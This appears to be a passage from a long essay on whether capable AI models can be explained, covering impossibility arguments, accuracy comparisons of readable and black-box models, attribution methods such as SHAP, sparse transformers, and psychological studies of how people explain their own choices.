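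These networks are tiny, but the same point applies to larger ones. The digit-reading network takes 784 pixels as input and has 79,510 parameters. If each pixel is either black or white, describing a random yes/no function of the pixels takes about 2^784 bits. The network's parameters take up about 2.5 million bits, and together with a little code they describe exactly what it does. The network is therefore far simpler than a random function, but its description is still far too long for anyone to read. So neither the counting argument nor the preference for simple functions establishes whether trained networks have short explanations.

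A low K doesn't make a system understandable either. AlphaZero, a game-playing system from DeepMind, learned by playing against itself. A program containing the rules of the game, the training procedure and the starting value of the random-number generator could in principle reproduce all its parameters, so their K is low. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) argues against concluding that AlphaZero learned little or nothing, although the standard theories of information seem to imply this. The problem arises because K sets no limit on how long a program may run. Rao equates K with the mental resources a person needs to understand a function, but someone with the short program for AlphaZero would still not know why it made a particular move.

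AlphaZero also creates a problem for Rao's theorem that no regulatory framework can simultaneously pursue unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that people can interpret, and negligible error in those explanations. Rao assumes that unlimited capability brings unlimited K, but AlphaZero plays extremely well with a small K. The proof also relies on the claim that the error becomes substantial as the gap between the model's complexity and human limits grows. Rao cites the trade-off theorem for this, but the bound in that theorem doesn't depend on the gap, and the lender with the 500 favoured accounts shows that the gap can grow while errors become rarer. Rao's theorem does hold for complex yes/no systems if "negligible" means that the explanation never fails on any conceivable input. Rao's practical advice is more modest and doesn't need the theorem. Rao recommends that regulators specify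 what an explanation is for, which inputs it must cover and how much error they will accept.

### Suzuki and Wang's inequality

A chatbot gives each possible reply a probability, and the inequality in Suzuki and Wang's paper, from May 2026, covers systems of this kind. Let *Q*(*y*|*x*) be the probability that the system gives output *y* for input *x*. Suzuki and Wang measure performance by log-loss, −log *Q*(*y*|*x*), where *y* is the output that the real world supplies. A system that gave the right output a probability of 1/8 has a loss of 3 bits, and better systems have lower losses. An explanation for the input *x* is completely faithful if a fixed program can use its text to calculate the probability of every possible output, as precisely as anyone wants. Finally, C(*y*|*x*) is the length of the shortest program that produces *y* when given *x*. If ℓ is the length of the explanation in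 bits, then on average over the inputs and outputs the system meets,

log-loss + ℓ + 2 log(ℓ + 1) ≥ C(*y*|*x*) + *c*

where *c* is a constant that doesn't depend on the system.

The proof turns an explanation into a compression method. Someone with the explanation knows how probable each output is, so they can use a standard code that gives likely outputs short codewords. The codeword for *y* is about −log *Q*(*y*|*x*) bits long. Together, the explanation and the codeword are enough to produce *y* from *x*, so their combined length can't be much less than that of the shortest program that does so. Unlike the Complexity Gap Theorem, this result relates the length of an explanation to the system's performance.

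Suzuki and Wang conclude that four conditions can't all hold:

- The system works in an environment where the right outputs are complex.
- It performs well.
- People can interpret its explanations, which requires them to be short.
- The explanations are completely faithful.

Suzuki and Wang argue that developers usually can't change the environment and won't accept poor performance, and that a long explanation is useless. A model's parameters, for example, are a completely faithful explanation of it, but a small language model with 7 billion parameters, stored at 8 bits each, takes up 56 billion bits. They estimate that a person reading day and night gets through about 4 billion bits a year, so reading the parameters would take 14 years. They therefore recommend giving up complete faithfulness and explaining only the parts of a system's behaviour that matter for its use. They also say that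 AI governance should assume explanations will always be incomplete.

The inequality is much less restrictive than these file sizes suggest. Suppose the right reply to a question has a complexity of 10,000 bits and the system's loss is 2,000 bits. Leaving aside the small terms, a completely faithful explanation for that question needs at least 8,000 bits. At 7 bits per character, that is about 1,140 characters, which fits on one page.

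The output's length also limits how long an explanation the inequality can require. A program can always store *y* and print it, so C(*y*|*x*) is at most the length of *y* plus a constant. Suzuki and Wang don't draw this consequence, but it follows from their definition of a universal computer in the appendix. If the output is a single "yes" or "no", as in a loan decision, the right-hand side is at most a fixed constant, however large the model is, so the inequality imposes practically no limit. It can require a long explanation if the output is an image made of millions of bits, or if someone wants an account of all the network's activations, which Suzuki and Wang then count as part of the output.

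Even when outputs are long, the loss alone may satisfy the inequality. If a question has thousands of equally good replies, even the best possible system can't predict which one a particular person would write, so its loss is high. Suzuki and Wang show in their appendix that the inequality requires long explanations only when the outputs are far more complex than they are unpredictable. Their example is an environment that always supplies the same long, patternless text. A perfect system has zero loss because it has memorised the text, so a complete account of its behaviour has to contain the text.

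Whether ordinary conversation is like this is an empirical question. Suzuki and Wang acknowledge that if someone wrote a short program that produced the right replies, the complexity would be small and the four conditions would no longer conflict. They think this is unlikely because text generation was poor until large language models arrived, but they call their view a hypothesis.

Their use of "faithful" can also mislead. When they write that explanations will remain unfaithful, they mean that no short text will capture the whole distribution of outputs. A letter telling a loan applicant that her postcode made the difference fails their test even if everything in it matches what the lender's system computed.

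### Computational irreducibility

The proofs by Rao and by Suzuki and Wang concern the length of a description, while Stephen Wolfram's argument in *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?* (2024) concerns whether a computation can be shortcut. If a process is computationally irreducible, the only way to learn its result is to run it. Even very simple rules seem to produce such behaviour. Wolfram argues that a system whose behaviour people can understand and guarantee in advance has to be reducible, and therefore can't use the full power of computation. He thinks forcing machine learning to be understandable would probably have prevented its successes.

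Wolfram's evidence comes from small models that he can draw in full. One is a grid of black and white cells in which each row determines the next. At each position, one of two simple rules decides the cell's colour. Wolfram wanted an arrangement of the two rules in which a pattern that starts from one black cell dies out after exactly 50 steps. His program changed one randomly chosen position at a time and kept the change unless it made the result worse. It repeatedly found arrangements that met the goal, but most were so tangled that he could not identify a mechanism that made them work.

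But Wolfram also found that a person can build a simple solution by putting a single instance of the second rule in the right place. Random changes normally miss this arrangement, though it meets the goal just as well as the tangled ones. So in this example, the opacity comes from the search method. Wolfram admits that it isn't obvious whether machine learning needs irreducible processes for the problems people care about. He also expects the arrangements his program found to be irreducible because they look complicated, but he doesn't prove it.

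Irreducibility limits prediction more than it limits explanation after the event. People can find out whether a particular cell mattered by running the process twice in full, with and without a change to that cell, so they don't need a shortcut. Wolfram also describes an "important loophole": every irreducible process contains pockets of reducibility, regularities that people can describe without following each step, such as the laws of gases. He doubts only whether the regularities in a trained network will be ones that people care about, and nobody can settle that without looking inside networks.

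### Cheng's argument from expert systems

Cheng (2026), in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, goes further than Rao and claims that the part of a language model that nobody can explain is the part that makes it valuable. Cheng starts with expert systems, the dominant form of AI in the 1980s. Their developers interviewed specialists, such as doctors, and wrote down what they learned as IF-THEN rules for a computer to follow. These systems worked in some narrow fields but failed as a general approach.

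Cheng argues by contradiction that no one can fully explain a language model. If someone could, there would be a set of human-readable rules that describes the model's behaviour on every input, and those rules would be equivalent to an expert system. But forty years of experience have shown that expert systems are weaker than language models, so the rules can't match the model.

Cheng explains the failure of expert systems through tacit knowledge, Michael Polanyi's 1966 idea that "we know more than we can tell". For example, a cyclist can stay upright without being able to say how. The sociologist Harry Collins thought that physics could in principle explain this skill completely, and that people can't ride by the equations only because they can't calculate fast enough. Cheng disagrees, citing the story of Cook Ding, a master butcher in the ancient Chinese book *Zhuangzi*. The best angle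 for the cook's wrist depends on the gap between the bones, which depends on how deep the blade has gone, which depends on the force of the last cut and therefore on the earlier angle of the wrist. Cheng concludes that no list of separate rules, however long, can capture variables that continuously affect one another.

The argument uses "expert system" in two senses. When Cheng says that readable rules amount to an expert system, the term covers any set of rules that people can read, wherever the rules came from. The historical evidence covers only the systems that people built, mostly by asking specialists what they knew. Those projects show that interviews are a poor way to obtain rules, but not that rules found by other means, such as studying a trained network, would be just as weak. Polanyi's remark doesn't show this either, since it is about what skilled people can say about their own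 skill, and an outsider with measuring instruments may discover things that they can't report.

Whether a readable set of rules can be as capable as a neural network depends on what "readable" means. If it means that people can read each rule, a printout of the network is readable, because each line is a plain arithmetic instruction, and it is exactly as capable as the network. Cheng would no doubt reply that nobody can take in the whole printout. But if "readable" means short enough to take in, Cheng needs evidence that every short set of rules is weak, including those nobody has found yet. That may well be true for a large language model, but it is a hypothesis, which Suzuki and Wang also adopt, and the history of expert systems gives it only modest support.

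Continuous interaction isn't an obstacle in principle either. Every planet's path depends on the positions of all the others at every moment, and Newton's laws describe this in a few lines of symbols. Cheng even cites theories that describe skilled movement with differential equations, which are finite strings of symbols. Neural networks also don't need continuous quantities. Computers store their parameters as finite strings of bits, and Wolfram found that a small network still worked roughly as before when he rounded its parameters to a limited set of values.

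Cheng also argues that Gödel's incompleteness theorem prevents a sufficiently complex formal system from fully describing itself, so a language model couldn't explain itself. The theorem concerns statements about arithmetic that such a system can neither prove nor disprove. It doesn't prevent self-description, and programmers can write programs that print their own complete source code.

Even if the proof by contradiction worked, it would show only that no readable set of rules captures everything a model does, not that each valuable ability is unexplainable. For example, a model's ability to add two numbers could be both valuable and easy to explain. Cheng's practical conclusion is milder than the paper's title, since Cheng accepts that even an approximate local causal understanding of a model is valuable for science and safety.

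### What the proofs leave open

The proofs show that no explanation of a system can be short, exact and complete if the system's behaviour is complex enough. A one-page description won't match a large language model on every input, unless the model is far simpler than anyone expects. This supports the claim that any explanation people can follow must leave things out. The theorems don't show how much the omissions matter, since they allow anything from one error in a billion to a description that is hardly better than guessing.

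None of the proofs rules out partial, local or contrastive explanations. An applicant might ask why the lender refused her but approved her colleague, and the answer might be her postcode. That answer doesn't assign an output to every possible applicant, so it isn't an explanation by Rao's definition, and the complexity of the lender's model sets no minimum on its length. The theorems don't guarantee that a short answer exists, though, and the lender with 2,000 small facts may not have one. Whether one exists depends on the question and the system, so a developer has to investigate each case. Partial explanations can also go wrong in other ways, and Suzuki and Wang cite separate impossibility theorems for methods that score the importance of each input.

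Sarkar (2022), in *Is explainable AI a race against model complexity?*, accepts that explanations of a fixed size must leave out more as models grow, but he points out that people explain themselves adequately every day. An employee who arrives late says that her bus was cancelled and she had to walk, and her explanation wouldn't be any longer if her brain had twice as many neurons.

A developer could therefore accept every valid theorem here, keep the most capable model and still answer particular questions about it. The theorems limit how a given system can be described, but they don't establish whether a simpler model would have done the job equally well. Only tests on real tasks can show how much accuracy a readable system would lose.

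## Comparisons of readable and unreadable models

*Statistical Modeling* (Breiman, 2001) includes an influential comparison of decision trees with random forests. A decision tree sorts cases by a series of yes/no questions, and anyone can follow a case down to its prediction. Breiman, a statistician and former consultant, had used a large tree to study delays in Colorado's criminal courts and showed it to the state's judges. One of its questions was whether a case came from District N, and on the way out he heard one judge tell another, "I knew those guys in District N were dragging their feet."

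A random forest contains 50, 100 or more trees. Each tree grows from a slightly altered version of the data, with some randomness in its questions, and the forest predicts the outcome that most of its trees predict. Nobody can follow a hundred trees the way the judges followed one. The table gives the percentage of test cases that each method got wrong on five of Breiman's ten data sets.

| Data set | Single tree | Random forest |
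|---|---|---|
| Printed letters | 12.4 | 3.4 |
| Handwritten digits | 17.1 | 6.2 |
| Breast cancer | 5.9 | 2.9 |
| Types of glass | 30.4 | 22.0 |
| Diabetes | 25.3 | 24.2 |

The forest did better on all ten. Breiman concluded that accuracy generally requires more complex methods, and called this the Occam dilemma, after the principle that simpler explanations are better. He advised aiming for accuracy first and then trying to understand the model.

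But the accuracy lost by using a readable model varied widely from task to task. The forest made nearly three-quarters fewer errors than the tree on letters but only about 4 per cent fewer on diabetes, where both methods were wrong about a quarter of the time. The trees also came from CART, a 1984 algorithm that chooses each question for its immediate benefit and may miss a better combination. Breiman's figures therefore measure the accuracy lost with one readable method, and a better one might have lost less.

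### A chart without data

DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, made the picture of this trade-off familiar. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a briefing for researchers who wanted to join the agency's new programme, Gunning (2016) plotted prediction accuracy against explainability. The chart showed the methods on a downward slope, with deep learning more accurate than decision trees but harder to explain.

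The slope was not based on measurements. Gunning labelled the explainability axis "(notional)". Gunning and Aha also called the graph notional in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (2019), though they wrote that there "seems to be an inherent tension" between performance and explainability. Rudin objects in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that the axes have no units and that nobody has said which algorithms or data would produce such a curve. She asks whether it would be fair to compare CART with a 2018 deep network and conclude that readable models are less accurate.

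DARPA's own researchers later found cases that don't fit the slope. Turek's *Explainable AI (XAI)* describes Guided Zoom, which checks whether the evidence an image classifier used for a decision resembles the evidence it relied on in training. Using it to correct doubtful predictions raised accuracy from 82.3 to 85.0 per cent on photographs of birds and from 87.5 to 88.9 per cent on aircraft. The network remained unreadable, but a tool first built for explanation made it more accurate.

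### Predicting arrests and loan defaults

Rudin's main claim is that simple and complex methods often perform about equally well on structured data, once someone has prepared it carefully. Structured data here means tables whose columns have a plain meaning, such as age or the number of missed payments. She had worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, using records that went back to the 1890s. On a fixed version of the data, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1 per cent. Her team gained much more by reading the models, which revealed mistakes in the data and false assumptions about how the records were produced.

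Her best-known example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. It takes more than 130 factors. Rudin compares it with a complete model that CORELS, a learning algorithm, produced from records in Broward County, Florida:

- If the person is a man aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
- Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
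- Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, predict no arrest.

Rudin reports that both models make similar proportions of each kind of error. In a 2018 study of the same county, Julia Dressel and Hany Farid found that COMPAS was right about 65 per cent of the time, and that a formula using only age and the number of previous convictions was right about 67 per cent of the time.

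The comparison with COMPAS does little to test Weinberger's argument, because COMPAS is opaque only because the company keeps it secret. Experts designed it by hand, and Rudin says its documentation suggests people could read it if it were published. Dressel and Farid made a more relevant comparison when they trained a more complex, non-linear model on seven factors and found that it did no better than the two-factor formula. Rudin cites other studies in which readable and standard machine-learning methods were about equally accurate under many definitions of reoffending. All these methods are wrong about a third of the time, probably because much of what leads to an arrest happens after release and isn't in the person's file.

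A short model also gives clerks fewer chances to make mistakes. If a clerk has a 1 per cent chance of mistyping each answer, about 73 per cent of forms with 130 answers will contain at least one error, compared with about 3 per cent of forms with three answers.

In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO ran a competition to predict defaults on home-equity credit. It told entrants to build a black box and then explain it. One team submitted a readable model instead and won a prize. Rudin reports that readable and unreadable models performed equally well on the data. Both kinds typically classify 70 to 75 per cent of these applicants correctly.

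The winning entry was an additive model, which gives each factor its own curve and adds the results, as in *f*₁(income) + *f*₂(missed payments) + *f*₃(age). Anyone can see from the income curve how many points each level of income earns. Sven Kruschel and colleagues tested such models more widely in 2024, comparing seven kinds of additive model with seven common machine-learning methods on twenty tables. After 68,500 training runs, they concluded that there is no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability for tabular data.

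Unreadable methods have improved too. TabPFN, which Noah Hollmann and colleagues described in *Nature* in January 2025, is a neural network trained on millions of artificial tables before being applied to real ones. On tables of up to 10,000 rows, it beat other leading methods that had been tuned for hours. TabArena, a 2025 benchmark of 51 data sets, also found that networks like this did best on small tables, while boosted trees (large collections of trees, each correcting the earlier ones) remained strong. The leading methods were all unreadable. A ranking can exaggerate the difference, since a method that always wins by a tenth of a percentage point still comes first. But the claim that readable models are as accurate as unreadable ones on tables has to be rechecked as new methods appear.

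### Why an accurate simple model may exist

The best argument against Breiman's dilemma starts from an observation in the same 2001 paper. There are 142,506 ways to choose five predictor variables from thirty. Breiman noted that many of these sets usually give errors within 1 per cent of the lowest, but lead to different conclusions about which variables matter. He called this the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime.

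Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, turned the idea into a measurement. Let L(*f*) be the error of a model *f* on the training data, and let *f̂* be the best model in some large class. The Rashomon set contains every model in the class for which

L(*f*) ≤ L(*f̂*) + θ

where θ is the loss of accuracy that the developer will tolerate, such as 0.01. The Rashomon ratio is the share of the whole class that belongs to this set. The argument then has three steps. Limited or noisy data allow many different models to be nearly as good as the best. A large and varied set of good models probably includes some simple ones. So a readable model with nearly the best accuracy probably exists, even if nobody has found it.

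The second step depends on numbers. Suppose that a fraction *r* of all the complex models are good, and that *m* simple models are scattered among them at random. The chance that every simple model misses the good set is about (1 − *r*)^*m*. If *r* is 1 per cent and there are 500 simple models, that chance is below 1 per cent. If *r* is one in a million, the 500 simple models will almost certainly all miss. (One table in the preprint makes the condition look far too easy. For 100,000 simple models it requires a ratio of only about 0.00000005 per cent, while the formula in the text gives about 0.005 per cent.)

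Semenova and colleagues acknowledge that nobody chooses simple models at random. They also show that a large Rashomon set guarantees a simple, accurate model if the error changes smoothly and the simple class has a member close to every complex model. A developer can't calculate the Rashomon ratio for future cases, but if several very different algorithms perform about equally well on her data, the set is probably large and a search for a readable model is worth the effort.

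Records about people may produce large Rashomon sets because their outcomes are hard to predict. Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, study what happens when chance alters the outcomes. If chance flips each yes/no outcome with probability ρ, a model whose error rate would have been *e* has an error rate of

ρ + (1 − 2ρ)*e*

With ρ at 20 per cent, error rates of 5 and 10 per cent rise to 23 and 26 per cent. The gap shrinks from five points to three, so more models fall within any fixed tolerance. Measured errors also become less reliable. A careful analyst will notice that complicated models do well on the training data and badly on new cases, and will switch to a simpler class. Semenova and colleagues found that simpler classes had larger Rashomon ratios on 19 data sets, and proved this for decision trees under certain assumptions.

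In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, Rudin (2025) argues that Breiman overlooked how his first observation undermined his second. This claim is stronger than the evidence supports. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (Rudin, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) says that researchers have proved the link between noise and many good models only in specific cases, and it describes the link from many good models to simple ones as a correlation.

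Crook, Schlüter and Speith (2023) point to the same weakness in *Revisiting the Performance-Explainability Trade-Off in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*. In some fields the set may be small, or contain no simple models. A decision tree is readable only while it stays small, so a model from a "readable" class isn't necessarily readable. A proof that a model exists doesn't help a developer find it, since finding the best decision tree is a computationally hard problem.

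Software has partly resolved the last objection. CORELS minimises the fraction of cases misclassified plus a penalty for every rule, so it adds a rule only if the gain in accuracy exceeds the penalty. It found the best possible list for the Broward County data in under a minute. According to *VAR* (2025), programs can now list every member of the Rashomon set for decision trees and for additive models. The other two objections stand. The argument gives a developer good reason to look for a readable model when outcomes are noisy and the columns are meaningful, but much less reason when the input nearly determines the answer, as it does with printed letters. Breiman's own figures follow this pattern.

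### The pneumonia patients with asthma

All these comparisons score models on past records, and a case from medicine shows what such a score can miss. In the mid-1990s, American researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that doctors could treat low-risk patients at home. The most accurate was a neural network. Its score was 0.86 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a standard readable method. (The score is the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived.)

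A separate program, which learned readable rules from the same data, had found that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. This was true because hospitals had sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked very well. A system that used the pattern to send these patients home would have taken away the care that kept them alive. The researchers could have corrected the network for asthma, but they worried that it had learned similar patterns that no one had noticed, so they decided not to use it on patients.

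Rich Caruana, who had trained the network, returned to the problem with colleagues in 2015. They used the records of about 14,000 patients to fit an additive model that also allowed some pairs of factors to interact. It scored about 0.86, slightly above a random forest. Its curves showed the asthma effect again, and also a lower risk for patients with chest pain or heart disease, probably for the same reason. A doctor could correct the model by changing only the asthma term.

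More testing on hospital records would not have exposed the danger, because the asthma patients in the test set had also received intensive care. Correcting the asthma term could lower the model's score on those records while making it safer to use. So if "capability" means good results for patients, the readable model was more capable than a neural network with the same score. The doctors had to know already that asthma is dangerous, and a reader who didn't might have accepted the curve. Someone who suspected the problem could also have found it in the neural network by switching asthma on and off in the input, so reading the model helped most with patterns that nobody had thought to test.

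### Adding an explanation afterwards

A developer who keeps an unreadable model can explain its outputs afterwards with LIME, which fits a simple formula around one input, or with SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017. SHAP uses a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members.

SHAP starts from the model's average output and reveals the applicant's details one at a time, recording how much the output moves at each step. Because the result can depend on the order, it averages over every possible order. The contribution of factor *i* is

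φ_*i* = average over all orders of [ *v*(S with *i* added) − *v*(S) ]

where S is the set of factors already revealed and *v*(S) is the average output when those factors have the applicant's values and the rest have other people's. Suppose the invented lender's applicants have an average income of 40,000 and half a missed payment each, and a quarter of them live in flagged postcodes. The average score is then 20 − 2 − 1.5 = 16.5. The refused applicant scored 8. SHAP divides the difference of −8.5 into −2 for her income, −2 for her missed payment and −4.5 for her postcode.

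SHAP can also handle the case of the man who would still have been refused if only his missed payment or only his postcode had been different. Suppose the baseline is a man with the same income, a clean record and an unflagged postcode, whom the lender would approve. Whichever of the two facts SHAP adds first turns the approval into a refusal, and the second changes nothing. Averaged over both orders, each fact gets half the responsibility.

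When there are many factors, software can't try every combination, so it estimates the average. Mixing one person's details with another's can also create impossible applicants, such as a 20-year-old with thirty years in the same job.

A more basic problem is that the contributions may not answer the user's question. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022; published in PNAS in 2024) proves this for methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its contributions add up to the difference between the output and the baseline. It is linear if its contributions for the sum of two models equal the sums of its contributions for each model. SHAP has both properties. If the class of possible models is flexible enough, any contribution can occur with any pattern of behaviour close to the input, so the user can learn nothing about that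 behaviour from the contribution alone.

Suppose two networks score applicants by income alone. Both give one applicant a score of 10 and average 6 across all applicants, so SHAP assigns her income a contribution of +4 in each. But earning slightly more would raise her score in the first network and lower it in the second. The SHAP values don't show this difference because they compare her score with the average for all applicants, not with the scores of people who earn slightly more than she does.

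Bilodeau and colleagues conclude that a test which uses only such contributions may do no better than random guessing at questions like hers. SHAP is still informative for some models, such as the lender's three-factor formula, where a point of income has the same effect everywhere. The theorem also leaves open other ways to explain a flexible model. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model repeatedly to find out. For example, someone could enter a slightly higher income to learn whether a raise would help the applicant.

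*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) adds a limit that comes from the Rashomon effect. Suppose income and rent nearly always rise together, and two equally accurate models exist, one relying on income and the other on rent. A faithful ranking of the factors puts income first for one model and rent first for the other. A ranking can't be both faithful and stable, meaning the same across equally good models, unless it leaves the two factors unranked. A computer has checked the paper's proof. The result matters a great deal to a scientist who wants to know whether income or rent predicts default, but less to a refused applicant, who is asking about the one model the lender used.

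Rudin makes a different complaint, that an explaining model can imitate a black box while relying on other factors. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a formula that included race to COMPAS scores, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may use only age and criminal history, which are correlated with race. The formula would then predict the scores well but still be wrong about how COMPAS computes them. She also shows two heat maps that mark which parts of a photograph mattered to a classifier. They look almost the same, although one is meant to explain why the picture might be a husky and the other why it might be a flute.

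Crook and colleagues answer that developers can test explanations and discard the bad ones. In one set of checks, some heat-map methods responded to what the network had learned and others did not. They also think Rudin's comparison is uneven, because she allows experts months to refine a readable model but judges black boxes by quick, general-purpose explanations. A fair comparison would give both approaches the same time and money.

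### Images and language

Readable models have done worst on images and text. In Breiman's tests, a single decision tree misclassified about one handwritten digit in six, while a neural network adapted to the same data by its developers misclassified one in twenty. Crook and colleagues point out that researchers spent decades designing features for images and language by hand, but networks that learned their own features then did better. They conclude that some tasks probably depend on patterns too complex for a simple model to use.

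One response is to make part of the network readable. Rudin describes an image classifier with an extra layer that compares parts of a new picture with parts of its training pictures. It might label a bird a clay-coloured sparrow because the head, throat and feathers resemble those of sparrows in the training pictures. The classifier bases its answer on these comparisons, so they are not an explanation added afterwards. These networks have been about as accurate as the ones they were built from. But an ordinary neural network still computes how similar the parts are. A reader can see that the classifier treats two throats as alike, but may not be able to tell whether it was responding to colour, texture or lighting.

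At OpenAI, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) tried to make entire language models easier to read. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, they trained small transformers, the type of network behind today's chatbots, on computer code. After each training step, they kept the largest weights, or multipliers, and set the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand remained. Each neuron could therefore connect to only a few others, so the model had less scope to spread one task across thousands of connections.

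To see what became readable, the researchers gave the models simple tasks, such as closing a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they removed as much of the network as they could while keeping its performance, and called what remained the circuit. In sparse models, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than in ordinary, dense models that predicted text equally well. When the researchers instead disabled only the circuit, performance on the task collapsed. Together, the two tests are good evidence that the circuit performs the task.

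The circuit for quotation marks is small enough to describe in words. One neuron detects that a quotation mark has appeared, and another registers whether it was single or double. Later in the network, an attention head (a component that copies information from earlier in the text) uses the first signal to find the opening mark and the second to choose the matching closing mark. This is a causal explanation in terms of the network's own parts.

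A sparse model needed roughly 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as a dense model of similar ability, both to train and to run. At a fixed size, setting more weights to zero made a model easier to read but worse at predicting text. Larger models had simpler circuits for the same ability. But the researchers had not managed to keep models readable beyond some tens of millions of non-zero weights, and leading language models are thousands of times larger. The researchers measured both sides of the trade-off that DARPA's chart only sketched, though for one design and a handful of simple tasks.

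Gao and colleagues also tried to use sparse models to study dense ones. They trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense model, with "bridges" that translate the activations of one into those of the other at each layer. If the translation is good, changing a readable part of the sparse model should have a corresponding effect in the dense one. A developer could then keep the capable dense model and use the sparse one to explain particular behaviours.

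A follow-up from July 2026, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tests whether people can understand single weights. It examines OpenAI's sparse coding model, a sparse and a dense model trained on simple stories, and an ordinary dense language model. A substantial fraction of the surviving weights in the sparse models could be explained individually, far more than in the dense ones, but this does not make the sparse models readable as a whole.

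### What a comparison can establish

A comparison is stronger evidence when the readable model matches the best black box than when it loses. A match means the black box is unnecessary for that task, at least on the measure used. After a loss, a better readable model may still exist, because the test covered only methods that someone had tried. The FICO competition is a reason for caution, since its organisers had assumed that no readable model would be good enough. There are stronger grounds for doubting that readable models can match black boxes on images and language, because many people have tried for decades, but their failure doesn't prove that it is impossible.

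Crook and colleagues suggest adding development time to the trade-off between accuracy and explainability. With a fixed budget, a team may have to choose between the two, and with a larger budget it may get more of both. On this view, how much accuracy a team loses by making a model readable depends on its resources. A hospital with six months and a good statistician might lose less accuracy on its pneumonia model than a start-up that must launch next week would lose on its own model.

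Rudin proposes making developers find out how much accuracy, if any, they would lose by using a readable model. Her stronger proposal would ban black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions whenever an equally accurate readable model exists. The weaker one would let a company sell its black box if it also reported how accurate readable methods were on the same task. The invented lender might then have to report 74 per cent accuracy for its network and 73 per cent for a short scoring rule, and justify using the network for a gain of one percentage point.

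## Experiments on how people and models explain themselves

Unlike a scoring formula or a decision tree, a language model can answer questions about itself. Anyone who asks one why it recommended refusing a loan gets a fluent answer within seconds, without rerunning or inspecting anything. But that answer may be a rationalisation. Psychologists have long studied the same problem in people, and researchers now test language models in much the same way.

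### What people can report

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a consumer survey in which 52 passers-by chose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. They chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most. Nobody gave the position of the stockings as a reason, and when the interviewers asked about it directly, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered.

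In another of their studies, 81 students memorised pairs of words such as "ocean–moon" and were later asked to name a detergent. Across eight tests like this, the pairs raised the share of students who gave the expected word (here "Tide") from 10 to 20 per cent. The students remembered nearly all the pairs but almost never cited them as a reason for their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mothers used it.

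People also reported influences that didn't exist. Nisbett and Wilson gave 152 students an extract from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some versions left out a passage about the baby's messy crib. The omission made no detectable difference to how moving the students found the extract, yet 86 per cent of those who had read the passage said it had added to the impact. Students who hadn't read the passage predicted almost the same effect as its readers reported.

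That last result suggests that people explain their responses the way a stranger would. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people judge what could plausibly have caused a response, rather than observing what did. People's reports are therefore correct when the real cause is also an obvious one.

These studies compare groups, so they can't show that any particular person was wrong about their reasons. If the word pairs raised the share answering "Tide" from 10 to 20 per cent, about half of those who gave that answer would have given it anyway, and may well have done so because their mothers used Tide. *Evidence for the rationalisation phenomenon is exaggerated* (Stafford, 2020) adds that nobody could have said which of the identical pairs in the stockings study was best. Shoppers who gave and defended an implausible answer may have been responding sensibly to a question they couldn't answer.

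In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) asked people to explain choices they hadn't made. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to point to the more attractive face in each pair. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the photograph the person had rejected, and asked why they had chosen it. People noticed the switch immediately in only 46 of 354 trials, or 13 per cent. Counting everyone who said afterwards that they had noticed, the figure was no more than 26 per cent. People were no more likely to notice the switch when the two faces looked very different.

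Some of the reasons people gave can't have caused their choices. For example, a person who had picked a blonde woman might say he chose her for her dark hair. Others gave reasons that fitted only the face they had originally picked, so part of their real preference had survived. They might mention a smile, for instance, when the woman in the photograph they were now shown looked solemn.

Raters judged these answers to be as detailed, emotional and confident as the reasons people gave when there had been no switch. Johansson and colleagues suggest that people may routinely make up reasons for ordinary choices too. Their experiment can't establish that, because the reasons given for unswitched choices may have been correct. But it does show that a listener can't tell a true explanation from a false one by how it sounds.

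The neuroscientist Michael Gazzaniga studied more extreme cases, in patients after surgeons had cut the main connection between the two halves of their brains to treat epilepsy. In these patients, each half sees only what appears on the opposite side, and usually only the left half can speak. *Divergent hemispheric reasoning strategies* describes a patient whose left half saw a chicken claw while his right half saw a snow scene. His right hand picked a picture of a chicken, and his left hand, which the right half controls, picked a shovel. When asked why, he said that the claw went with the chicken, and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. In *A little history goes a long way*, a patient stands up because his right half has read a command to stand, then says he needed to stretch. These cases show that people can give a fluent reason for an action without access to its cause,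 but they don't show how often people with intact brains do this.

Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, replied that research like Nisbett and Wilson's had asked people for information they never had. People can report what they were paying attention to, most reliably if they think aloud while they work. If they never paid attention to something, they can't remember it and have to guess. Ericsson and Simon also suggested a way to judge reports. Someone who says only that she broke a problem into parts may be guessing, but if she names the parts, and they fit the other evidence about how she solved it, she probably remembers them.

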